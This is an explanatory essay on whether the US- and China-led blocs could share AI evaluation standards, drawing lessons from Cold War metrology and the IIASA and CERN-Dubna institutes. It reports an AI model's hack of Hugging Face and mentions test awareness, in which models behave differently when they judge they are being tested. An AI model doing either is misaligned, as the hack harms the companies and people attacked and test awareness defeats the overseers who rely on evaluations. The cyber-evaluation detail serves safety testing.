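# Keeping AI evaluation standards shared between rival blocs

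## What would it mean for rival blocs to share AI evaluation standards?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to judge risk. An evaluation standard is an agreed way to run, score and report such a test, so that others can repeat it and rely on the result. Governments and companies test advanced models for abilities such as breaking into computer networks, but the two blocs that lead the field, one around the United States and one around China, mostly test separately. If they shared evaluation standards, testers in Washington and Beijing could understand each other's results even while their governments competed over chips, markets and weapons.

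### One test and the choices behind its score

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a typical evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers in four sections and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the model cannot affect real systems. An attacker can take full control of the network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and counted the steps it completed.

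Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and finished the whole path once. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. These results depend on both the model and the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits and software the testers use.

A model's score can depend on its token limit, which caps how many fragments of text it can read and write. Kimi K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled. The institute warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of just over five percentage points per doubling. Two laboratories could honestly publish those two figures for the same model, and a reader who saw only the percentages would think they came from different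 models. The finding covers cyber tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10 this is 65%, so one laboratory may report "solved" where another reports "10%" for the same model. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate *p* precisely, since one success in ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, finished the same path in three of ten attempts in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The difference between three in ten and one in ten is too small to rank the two models. The average number of steps, 22 against 17, is more informative.

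Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most these models could do. The public gets the same models with the safeguards on, and testing those versions would measure something different.

Elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, is the hardest part to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of ten members that includes both institutes, offers some guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts when they want to know what a model is capable of. A prompt that suits one model may fail with another, so treating models identically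 can be unfair. The same guidance warns about test awareness, in which a model judges, correctly or not, that someone is testing it and may behave differently as a result.

Even if scores on "The Last Ones" were perfectly repeatable, success would show only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks. The test has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a way in.

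### Five levels of sharing

"Sharing standards" can mean several things, and they ask very different amounts of trust. From least to most demanding:

1. With a common vocabulary, both sides use the same words for the same things. This is less trivial than it sounds. NAAIMES calls a set of test tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a "benchmark", keeping "evaluation" for the whole activity. When Washington and Beijing announced a new forum in September 2026, the White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council named it the AI Dialogue, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records.
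2. With common methods, each side runs and scores its tests in the agreed way, on its own models, and may keep the results to itself. The NAAIMES guidance works like this among its members. It leaves tests of AI agents, such as the network attack above, largely to other documents.
3. With exchanged results, each side also hands over its findings, with enough detail for the other to interpret them: the model version, the settings, the prompts, the scoring. Some of that detail is dangerous. The Canadian institute in the network argues for openness about method while withholding items such as biological or cyber test questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
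4. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's results or certificates without repeating the test. It has to trust the tester as well as the test.
5. In joint testing, the two sides plan and run an evaluation together, on the same model. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3, but they are allies, and the model came from the other bloc.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws a simpler distinction between coordination, where parties pursue agreed goals separately, and collaboration, where they work jointly. Common vocabulary and methods need only coordination, while joint testing requires collaboration. The ranking is by difficulty, and rivals need not follow it in order. Rivals who would never accept each other's certificates might still run a test together, because each could watch the other.

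Rival blocs can communicate about AI incidents without agreeing on how to evaluate AI systems. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or escapes its operator's control. In the summer of 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. A government that hears of such an event from a rival needs to know quickly which systems are affected, whether the attack is deliberate, and whom to call. It doesn't need to agree with the rival on how many tokens a fair test allows. The two sides need to agree beforehand on little more than roughly what is serious enough to report. Agreement on evaluation methods is slow even among friendly countries. NAAIMES, for example, began work in November 2024 and completed its first guidance document in July 2026.

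### Who the blocs are

A bloc here is a group of states and companies that share AI suppliers, rules and security ties. Two membership lists roughly outline the rival blocs. NAAIMES brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Even counting every EU member state, the two lists cover only about a third of the world's states, and belonging to one does not stop a country from buying the other side's technology.

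Companies and researchers also work across blocs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Open-weight models move between blocs most easily, because anyone can download their trained parameters, or "weights", and testers anywhere can examine the same copy. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint test, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that when the company came under attack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team turned to an open model from China.

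### Why common ground might matter, and why some doubt it

The most direct argument for common standards is that the risks cross borders. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can strip away its safeguards. An attacker in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Bucknall and colleagues list risks that no single actor can manage as one of the classic reasons rivals cooperate.

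A second danger is that one side misreads the other. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute treats that gap as preparation time for defenders. It also says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tune the tests to suit them. For Kimi K3, the hosting arrangements limited the joint team to a selection of tests, and the team based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A government that underestimates its rival will prepare too late, while one that overestimates its rival may cut its own safety testing to keep up. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave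 a similar reason for talking to Beijing: to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Shared standards would also spare third countries much of the work of repeating safety tests. Without them, a ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model may find that it cannot compare the two safety reports. It would then have to repeat the tests itself, with staff and computing power that most ministries lack.

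Two Western institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, with no Chinese institute taking part. This is good evidence for people who doubt that any of this requires an agreement. But the method works less well for a Chinese laboratory testing a closed American model, because the laboratory cannot download the model and cannot switch off its safeguards without the developer's help.

Others think common standards are unwise. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work may advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, or expose secrets, especially where the tests concern weapons. They add that a hostile partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, a view he repeated after the November summit, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump,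 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University acknowledges that both sides want to avoid catastrophe but thinks their competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Other countries are suspicious too. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Technical standards can also become outdated. One that fixed the token limits of early 2025 would by now understate what models can do.

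These objections apply much more strongly to some levels of sharing than to others, because a joint test of weapons knowledge could reveal a great deal, while a glossary reveals almost nothing. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and methods of verification may be suitable areas for cooperation. They compared risks but not benefits, so they found that such work is relatively safe but did not establish whether it would be worthwhile.

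### Where things stand, and why look to the Cold War

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. As of early December, no one appears to have published an evaluation standard for advanced models that both governments use.

Both countries sit on the international committee that writes general standards for testing AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published specification 42119-2, which adapts older software-testing standards to AI systems and helps testers choose methods according to risk. This is still far from an agreed test of whether a model can attack a network. Singapore has proposed a standard that comes closer, covering benchmarks and simulated attacks against AI systems, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. MLCommons,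 an industry group that builds benchmarks, lists that standard as still emerging. Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, but the agreement he highlighted on his return concerned human involvement in military decisions.

Rival blocs have so little direct experience of sharing AI evaluation standards that the Cold War is a useful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as deeply as Washington and Beijing do now, yet they worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping arms control progress. Their arrangements also went through crises, so we can see which ones lasted. The comparison may mislead in one important respect, because states owned the bombs but companies build the AI models. A government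 that agreed to a measurement could order its own test site to allow it. Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI hold their models' weights and employ the people who know how to get the best out of them, so a promise between two governments to test in the same way would achieve little until each had secured its own companies' cooperation.

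## How did weights and measures stay common during the Cold War?

The United States and the Soviet Union inherited a common kilogram, so they never had to negotiate one. On 20 May 1875, seventeen states, including the United States, France, Germany and the Russian Empire, signed the Metre Convention in Paris. It created a permanent laboratory for measurement standards and a way of governing it. The treaty was about seventy years old when the Cold War began, and it is still in force.

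### Three bodies and a vault with three keys

Member governments meet at the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where each has one vote. The Conference approves new definitions of units, sets the budget and elects the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). The Committee's 18 members each come from a different state and sit as specialists in measurement. They prepare the proposals on which the Conference votes, appoint consultative committees of experts for fields such as electricity and temperature, and supervise the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a laboratory just outside Paris. The Bureau's staff look after the international standards, compare national standards with them and organise the experts' meetings.

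In 1960 the Bureau still kept the original metre bar and kilogram in a vault that needed three keys. The Bureau's director held one, the French national archives held another, and the Committee's president held the third, so nobody, including the French state, could reach the standards alone.

The Soviet Union took over Russia's place in the treaty, and in 1960 its delegate described the country as a founding member. China did not join until 1977, so for most of the Cold War the treaty included the United States and the Soviet Union but not China. China was adopting metric units anyway, since a country can use them without belonging to the treaty or paying for it.

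### What the two sides did together

The Eleventh General Conference met in Paris in October 1960, five months after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and ten months before the Berlin Wall went up. Of the 36 member states, 33 sent voting delegates. NASA's *Transactions of the Meetings of the Eleventh General Conference* (1964), an English translation of the minutes, shows in unusual detail how the two sides dealt with each other.

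The delegates changed the definition of the metre by 31 votes to none. Since 1889 the metre had been the length of a platinum-iridium bar in the Bureau's vault. It became 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of a particular orange light from krypton-86 atoms. A well-equipped laboratory anywhere could produce that light, so countries depended less on an object in France. The Soviet delegate, V. O. Arutunov, who ran the main metrology institute in Leningrad, asked the Committee to choose further reference wavelengths, and everyone agreed.

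The same meeting gave the International System of Units, or SI, its name. A Soviet official, G. D. Bourdoun, chaired the commission that had prepared the system, but he was ill, so an Austrian colleague presented the report in Paris. The vote was 18 to 1 with 11 abstentions, and it did not split between the blocs. The delegates argued mostly about whether to give the unit of magnetic induction its own name, the tesla. The Soviet, West German and Yugoslav delegates wanted the name, while the Danish, Dutch and Italian delegates did not. The Belgian delegate worried that Conference decisions had the force of law in his country. Charles Volet, the Bureau's director, replied that no international police force existed to enforce them.

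Agreeing on the second took longer. In 1960 the Conference ratified a definition of it as a fraction of the year 1900, which astronomers had to work out from the movements of celestial bodies. The West German delegate pressed for an atomic standard. Arutunov had no objection but wanted to leave the researchers some freedom, and the Conference unanimously told the Committee to continue the work. The Thirteenth General Conference adopted an atomic definition in 1967 (BIPM, *Comptes rendus des séances de la treizième Conférence générale*), making the second 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a specified transition in caesium-133 atoms.

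Between conferences, the laboratories compared their measurements. In 1957 they agreed to circulate seven capacitors, devices that store electric charge, among nine laboratories. The capacitors served as transfer standards, stable objects that laboratories pass around so that each can measure the same thing. They went first to the Leningrad institute, then to the East German office in Berlin, and by October 1960 they had reached the West German institute in Braunschweig.

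Some of this work helped settle scientific questions across the blocs. German researchers had found that the practical temperature scale was probably about 1.5 degrees too low near 1,000 °C, and new Soviet measurements confirmed this. The Bureau had found that the accepted values for the strength of gravity were about 13 milligals (roughly 13 parts in a million) too high, and Soviet metrologists were already applying a correction of 12.8 milligals at home. Arutunov wanted to adopt a correction internationally at once, but he joined a unanimous vote to wait for more measurements.

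### What they fought about

The worst political dispute was over East Germany. Seven East German officials could not attend because the French government had not given them visas. Arutunov protested in the opening session. The draft minutes circulated a week later no longer mentioned East Germany, and Volet admitted that the omission was deliberate. He said the two Germanies had coexisted inside the Bureau for ten years under a very delicate informal arrangement.

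The West German delegation replied that the treaty had only one German member and that West Germany held its vote. Arutunov pointed out that East Germany also paid its share, and he objected to "a nation whose only right consists in paying contributions". The Conference approved the minutes by 19 votes to 7. Finland abstained and said it regretted the French decision. The published version does include Arutunov's opening protest.

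Czechoslovakia's delegate went further, asking the Conference to send France an official note. The delegate also suggested that if France would not admit every member's delegates, the Bureau's new laboratories should be built in another country, or even its headquarters moved. The French delegate would not discuss the visas, but said the Committee's officers were seeking a non-discriminatory headquarters agreement with France. The Conference voted unanimously to have one negotiated. In the table of national contributions, Arutunov and the Conference's secretary found a way of listing the two Germanies that both sides accepted. The East Germans still had no seat that October, but their laboratory had already taken its turn with the capacitors.

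Smaller quarrels arose over a proposal by the Soviet Union and Romania to invite more countries to join. The text welcomed the Asian and African nations "on the path of independent development", but the Committee cut that passage because somebody might read it politically. The American delegate, A. V. Astin, objected to another passage, which urged members to use their economic ties to persuade others to join. Arutunov agreed to drop the word "economic". Astin still opposed the text, but it passed by 18 votes to 9.

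A Soviet proposal to reform the Committee could have changed the system more deeply by giving the seats to states, chosen for geographic balance. Each state would have named its own expert. The Conference postponed the whole treaty revision, so the specialists kept their seats. In the elections that followed, the Romanian and Polish candidates lost heavily, but Bourdoun won re-election with 28 of 32 votes.

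The longest argument was about money, and it did not follow the Cold War divide. Under the rules, any state could block a change in how members shared the costs, and Belgium was prepared to do so. The question came up at three sittings, and at the last one Belgium abstained instead. Terry Quinn's history of the Bureau covers "Financial matters and problems of the Cold War" at this conference under one heading, according to the contents list at Schweitzer Online. A later heading concerns the Thirteenth Conference's refusal to adopt the Bureau's proposed funding. Getting governments to pay was a recurring problem whatever the state of East–West relations.

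### Was metrology apolitical?

A natural explanation is that measures stayed common because they stood outside politics, and the participants often said so. The Committee said it cut the passage about newly independent nations because neutrality was part of its authority. To calm the dispute over East Germany, Volet quoted a Soviet delegate who had said in 1933 that political questions should wait for a more favourable moment.

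But the Bureau had political origins. Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* describes it as originally a means of reconciling France and Germany after their war of 1870–71. That can explain only part of its origin, since Quinn's chapter headings place the creation of the international commission on the metre in 1869, before the war. Neutrality also had unequal effects, because putting off the German question suited West Germany, which had the vote, and left East Germany outside.

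Unlike the delegates, I would describe metrology as full of politics. Its members habitually set the politics aside because they had good reasons to want the work to continue.

Weights and measures stayed common partly because sharing them cost states very little. In 1960 the Conference more than doubled the Bureau's annual budget, to 900,000 gold francs, or about $290,000 at the official gold price of the time. No state paid more than a tenth, so neither superpower's annual share exceeded about $29,000. The members also promised 1.8 million gold francs over two years for new laboratories. The Committee's president, André Danjon, called the sums in dispute minute compared with what states paid to other international organisations.

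The work was also useful to both sides, including in the fields where they competed hardest. The new laboratories were for measuring ionising radiation, which mattered for medicine, reactors and weapons. Danjon told the Conference that nuclear research, and the worldwide competition it had caused, had made common radiation measurements indispensable. The delegates unanimously approved the new section. Astin chaired the expert committee behind it. When Britain proposed a further resolution on working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Soviet and American delegates both thought it unnecessary, and Britain withdrew it. The French foreign minister made a similar case for industry, saying that precise standards had helped automated machine tools to spread. The American space agency also thought the minutes useful enough to translate.

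Finally, the comparisons gave away few secrets. When laboratories in Leningrad and Braunschweig measured the same capacitor, a harmless device familiar to both, each learned how well the other could measure capacitors. This had some intelligence value, because precise measurement supports precise manufacturing, but it revealed little about what the other side was building. A joint test of an AI model's dangerous abilities could reveal far more.

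Membership also demanded little change at home. In 1960 American and British mechanical industries hardly used metric units, yet both countries voted on the metre. Leaving would have gained a member nothing, since it would still have needed accurate standards but lost the means of checking them against everyone else's. Danjon made this point about Peru, which had recently withdrawn.

All these conditions held at once, so the history cannot show which mattered most or whether the system would have survived if one had been missing. The treaty's age probably also helped, because keeping an institution that already works is easier than founding one with an enemy.

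### From units to trade

Countries that share a kilogram don't have to accept each other's laboratory certificates or products. Other organisations handled the rules closer to trade. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, founded in 1955, drafts model rules for instruments whose readings have legal consequences, such as shop scales and fuel pumps. Its committee endorsed the future SI in 1958 and expected member countries to adopt it in law, according to NASA's translation. The Soviet Union also belonged to ISO from the organisation's founding in 1947. National standards bodies use ISO to agree on voluntary standards for products and processes.

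More people have a stake in standards for measuring instruments than in standards for units, and more still in standards for products. Hardly anyone loses money when physicists redefine the metre. A rule on how far a shop scale may err affects everyone who makes or owns one, and a product standard can force some factories to retool but not others. AI evaluation standards will probably be more like product standards, because a company could lose customers over a poor result.

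### Accepting each other's certificates

Metrologists set up their system for accepting one another's results after the Cold War, so it is not an example of Cold War rivals recognising each other's certificates. Directors of national metrology institutes, the laboratories responsible for their countries' measurement standards, first signed the arrangement in October 1999, nearly eight years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet and Western laboratories had passed the same capacitors between them about four decades earlier. On the scale of sharing from common vocabulary to joint testing, they therefore reached a form of joint testing long before mutual recognition.

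The arrangement set out in BIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) begins with key comparisons, in which national laboratories measure the same object and publish how far their results differ. Consultative committees choose comparisons that test the main techniques in each field, because testing everything would be impossible. Each participant reports a value and an uncertainty. In one comparison between 2010 and 2012, eleven laboratories, including the national laboratories of the United States and China and one from Taiwan, measured the flow through the same rotary gas meter.

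The responsible committee then calculates a reference value from the results. This value is the group's best shared basis for comparison, though BIPM acknowledges that an individual laboratory may have come closer to the real SI value. Occasionally no sensible reference value exists, and the committee compares the laboratories in pairs instead. Worldwide comparisons are normally open only to the most experienced laboratories. Others take part in regional comparisons, which are linked to the worldwide reference value by laboratories that take part in both. BIPM explains that the regional results do not change that value.

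A laboratory's degree of equivalence consists of its deviation from the reference value,

*d* = *x*(lab) − *x*(ref),

together with the uncertainty of that deviation, normally at the 95% level. Laboratories often combine the two in a single score:

*E* = |*x*(lab) − *x*(ref)| / √(*U*(lab)² + *U*(ref)²)

Here *U*(lab) and *U*(ref) are the 95% uncertainties of the laboratory's value and the reference value. A score of 1 or less means the two values agree within their stated uncertainties.

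In an invented example, a laboratory measures a one-kilogram weight and finds it 12 micrograms (µg) above its nominal mass, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The reference value is 4 µg above nominal, with an uncertainty of 8 µg. The deviation *d* is therefore 8 µg, and the combined uncertainty is the square root of 20² + 8², or about 21.5 µg. Dividing *d* by this gives an *E* of about 0.37, so the results agree comfortably.

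The formula assumes that the two values are independent. If the reference is a weighted average that includes this laboratory's own result, the plus sign under the root becomes a minus, and *E* rises to about 0.44. Even if every laboratory states its uncertainty correctly, about one in twenty will score above 1 by chance.

One weakness of the score is that a laboratory can lower it by stating a larger uncertainty. If the laboratory had found 30 µg instead of 12, its score would have been about 1.2, a disagreement. With a stated uncertainty of 25 µg instead of 20, the same result would just have passed.

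Under the arrangement, each laboratory publicly declares its calibration and measurement capabilities, meaning the quantities and ranges it can measure for customers and how accurately. A laboratory that inflates its uncertainty to pass a comparison therefore advertises a worse service. If a significant deviation remains unexplained, the laboratory must either withdraw the service from the public list or state a larger uncertainty.

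Other metrologists check these declarations before they are published. The laboratory needs a quality assurance system, and its regional organisation reviews the claims. Peers may visit to examine its procedures. A joint committee of the regional organisations and the Bureau then analyses the claims, and accepted entries go into a public database alongside the comparison results. Participating institutes agree to recognise one another's certificates for the services listed there.

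Thirty-eight member states and two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement in 1999. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). Part of its appeal may be that it is not a treaty, creates no legal obligations, and lets an institute leave on six months' notice. Governments hoped it would support wider trade agreements, but a signature commits only the institutes it covers, so a regulator in the same country can still reject a certificate that the institute recognises.

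## How did East–West research institutes fare when relations worsened?

Unlike the laboratories that passed capacitors from Leningrad to Braunschweig, scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, shared a building, a budget and a director. From 1973 Americans, Soviets and others worked together there on problems such as energy and water pollution. The White House withdrew its support in 1982, but private American money kept the United States in the institute until the government returned. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exchanged people and equipment with a Soviet-led institute at Dubna throughout the Cold War, but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024.

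*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) is a detailed political history of IIASA. McDonald worked at the institute and drew mainly on American documents, though he also interviewed some Soviet participants.

### An idea from the White House

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were looking for ways to pursue "bridge-building" with the Soviet bloc. They seem to have hoped that more contact would either mellow the Soviet system sooner or make its break-up safer. One early proposal was a school to teach Western management to Eastern Europeans. Johnson put it off because Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that it would undercut the American policy of not recognising East Germany.

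By November, Francis Bator, one of Johnson's national security aides, had a broader version. Capitalist and communist countries both had to run factories, subways and hospitals and clean up polluted water, so they could study these problems together. Johnson approved and gave the job to McGeorge Bundy, a former adviser who now ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin.

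Bundy visited five capitals in the early summer of 1967. In his widely circulated report, he never mentioned bridge-building and defended the institute purely on the value of its research. The US National Academy of Sciences did the same when it announced the institute's founding in 1972. The New York Times reported at the time that officials privately admitted hoping the institute would help liberalise the communist states.

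Arguing for the institute on its scientific merit helped Bundy recruit good scientists and gave both sides a reason to carry on when politics got in the way. But McDonald thinks the institute would probably never have existed without the appeal of better East–West understanding, even though the negotiators wrote far less about that.

Politics disrupted a planning meeting that Britain hosted at the University of Sussex in June 1968. Britain had invited West Germans but no East Germans. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, hinted that Gvishiani could bring an East German in his delegation. Moscow still pulled out by cable at very short notice, blaming tension over Berlin, and Poland and East Germany stayed away too.

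Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician who later became IIASA's first director, described the episode in a 1992 talk. The Westerners at Sussex considered going ahead without the Soviets but decided that nobody would take such an institute seriously. Raiffa thought the project was dead and remembered hearing nothing from Gvishiani until November. But letters that McDonald found show that Gvishiani wrote to Bundy in July to stress that he was still interested. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August had no evident effect on the talks.

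The founders signed the charter in London in October 1972. The twelve members came from Bulgaria, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, Italy, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. After the negotiators had objected to every other name, Raiffa suggested "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant. The term referred to using mathematical models to study large problems whose parts affect one another.

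### What each design choice solved

The status of East Germany was the hardest problem. The Soviet Union wanted East Germany to join, the United States did not recognise it, and West Germany opposed its full membership of international bodies. The negotiators therefore made the institute non-governmental, with scientific organisations as members instead of states. Governments still provided the money. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, passed the American contribution to the private National Academy of Sciences. An East German organisation became a founding member and insisted on paying as much as the West German one. At the weights and measures conference of 1960, East Germany had paid its share without getting a seat.

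The non-governmental form also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the matter, which gave Gvishiani more room to bargain. West Germany might have agreed without it. Chancellor Willy Brandt later told the British prime minister that he would have supported East German membership even if the institute had been intergovernmental.

The two sides also disagreed about who should run the institute. The Soviets wanted a strong governing council, while the Americans wanted a director free to hire and manage. Raiffa recalled that during talks in Moscow in 1969, Gvishiani, Bundy and a few others went for a walk in the woods and agreed that the council's chairman would be Soviet and the director American, which gave each side the office it cared about more. The voting rules also gave each bloc an effective veto, but Raiffa remembered only one real vote, on where to put the institute. The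 council decided everything else by talking until all could agree.

The members argued about hiring for about six months. The Western members insisted that no country could send scientists without the approval of the director, Raiffa. Under the compromise, the Soviet academy submitted lists of candidates and could add names if Raiffa wanted nobody on a list. By the time he left in 1975, the institute no longer had to choose from restricted lists. Raiffa also gave every researcher a fixed-term contract, because he could not tell in advance which Eastern candidates would do well.

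Gvishiani proposed making English the only official language. He thought arguments over language had ruined more international projects than anything else. At the first council meeting, he interrupted a Soviet colleague who had begun in Russian, then told a French member that if the Russians could speak English, surely he could too.

The negotiators had originally chosen Britain as the site, but that plan collapsed after Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. France and Austria then competed for the institute. Austria was neutral and cheaper, and it could exempt the institute from tax without a treaty. France needed an agreement between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign alongside East Germany. The dispute over East Germany therefore influenced both the choice of site and the form of membership.

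The founders agreed very early to keep to civilian subjects, unlike the American and Chinese weapons laboratories that held exchanges in the 1990s. Raiffa favoured long-range problems, which governments were less likely to interfere with. If governments did interfere, the institute could switch temporarily to work on mathematical methods.

The council was cautious even about civilian subjects. In 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because governments were then negotiating the law of the sea. Gvishiani at first asked the institute to avoid population, which his colleagues at home considered a capitalist problem. Three years later a Soviet review criticised the programme for omitting population, and the two men added the subject to a project on food. Testers of AI models cannot avoid sensitive subjects so easily, because they need to measure dangerous abilities.

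IIASA did no confidential research, so a spy would have found nothing secret there. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. Eastern members and Japan wanted national organisations to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a printed notice that the views were the authors' own.

In May 1970 Gvishiani's team gave Philip Handler, the academy president who had replaced Bundy as chief American negotiator, a document marked for his attention only. It hinted that the Soviets might join only if Washington exempted the institute from its embargo on computer exports. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not press it. If the Soviets had insisted, the talks about a research institute would have turned into talks about export controls. China could attach a similar condition about AI chip exports to joint work on testing.

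### Washington pulls out

Ronald Reagan's administration preferred isolating the Soviet Union to cooperating with it. In 1981 it proposed halving the National Science Foundation's budget for international programmes, and the foundation stopped funding IIASA. The stated reasons were that other programmes mattered more, the Soviets did not reciprocate, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it again from the next budget and added national security as a reason.

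An espionage allegation had already damaged the institute. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* reported that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, but he resigned at once to protect the institute and went home.

Congress again rejected the first three reasons. It also doubted that the evidence supported the security concern, but left that judgement to the president. The National Academy of Sciences read the classified documents and still wanted to stay in IIASA. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed the US withdrawal. He cited the lack of reciprocity and Soviet "abuse of the Institute", and said that staying would be inappropriate after martial law in Poland. IIASA could not have resolved that last objection by changing how it operated, because the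 objection had nothing to do with the institute's conduct.

Because the member was an academy, the government could withdraw its money without ending American membership. Raiffa and other supporters arranged for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, to take over the membership on 1 January 1983. The Academy raised $1.15 million for that year from foundations and companies, or 57% of the dues. The Soviet side paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before. The council tolerated the American shortfall for years, and in 1987 it lowered the official contributions to match what members were actually paying.

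British membership ended despite having the same legal form. The Royal Society withdrew in 1982, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan, though it later retracted the second reason. The Fellowship of Engineering offered to replace it but could not find the money. McDonald attributes the rescue of American membership to private foundations with the funds and expertise to step in, which he calls unique in IIASA's history.

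The Soviet Union nearly left too. Kosygin, who had backed the institute, died in 1980, and some officials saw no reason to pay if the United States did not. Senior officials had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani convinced his new superior that the country should stay. His superior then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who soon became the Soviet leader.

Research continued, but a programme that had brought in money from American companies closed. In 1984 American officials began to consider paying for individual projects, but security checks and scientific reviews took more than a year for each proposal.

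In 1989 the American Academy threatened to give up the membership unless the government restored full support. By then the Soviet threat looked smaller, and President George H. W. Bush wanted international centres for research on climate change. In November officials from several agencies found no remaining security objection, and in December Bush decided to take part again. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992.

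McDonald concludes that high-level support mattered most at the start of the negotiations, and the promise of first-rate research mattered most towards the end. He also concludes that having many members made the institute more stable, since one with only two would probably not have survived the loss of White House support. The two sides often agreed, he adds, because they wanted different things, as with the chairman and the director.

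McDonald's regrets are mostly about what happened in the member countries. The founders had promoted the institute at home themselves, and when they moved on, many of the national organisations lacked the influence or the interest to do it. McDonald would build stronger national backing, seek more money from industry and philanthropists, and put more into training, which Raiffa also regretted neglecting. Raiffa also regretted that the founders had expected to raise contributions later. By then other people were in charge and had less reason to pay more.

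### Dubna and CERN

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) opened at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956 as the Soviet answer to CERN, which twelve European countries, most of them Western, had founded two years earlier. Each side had its own laboratory, but people and equipment moved between them throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). CERN formalised its work with Soviet institutes in 1967 and imposed no sanctions when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, though the war helped sour relations between Moscow and Washington.

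Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended that tolerance. Within two weeks, CERN's council, which represents its member governments, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. In late March it applied similar measures to Dubna. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that CERN also stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia and Dubna.

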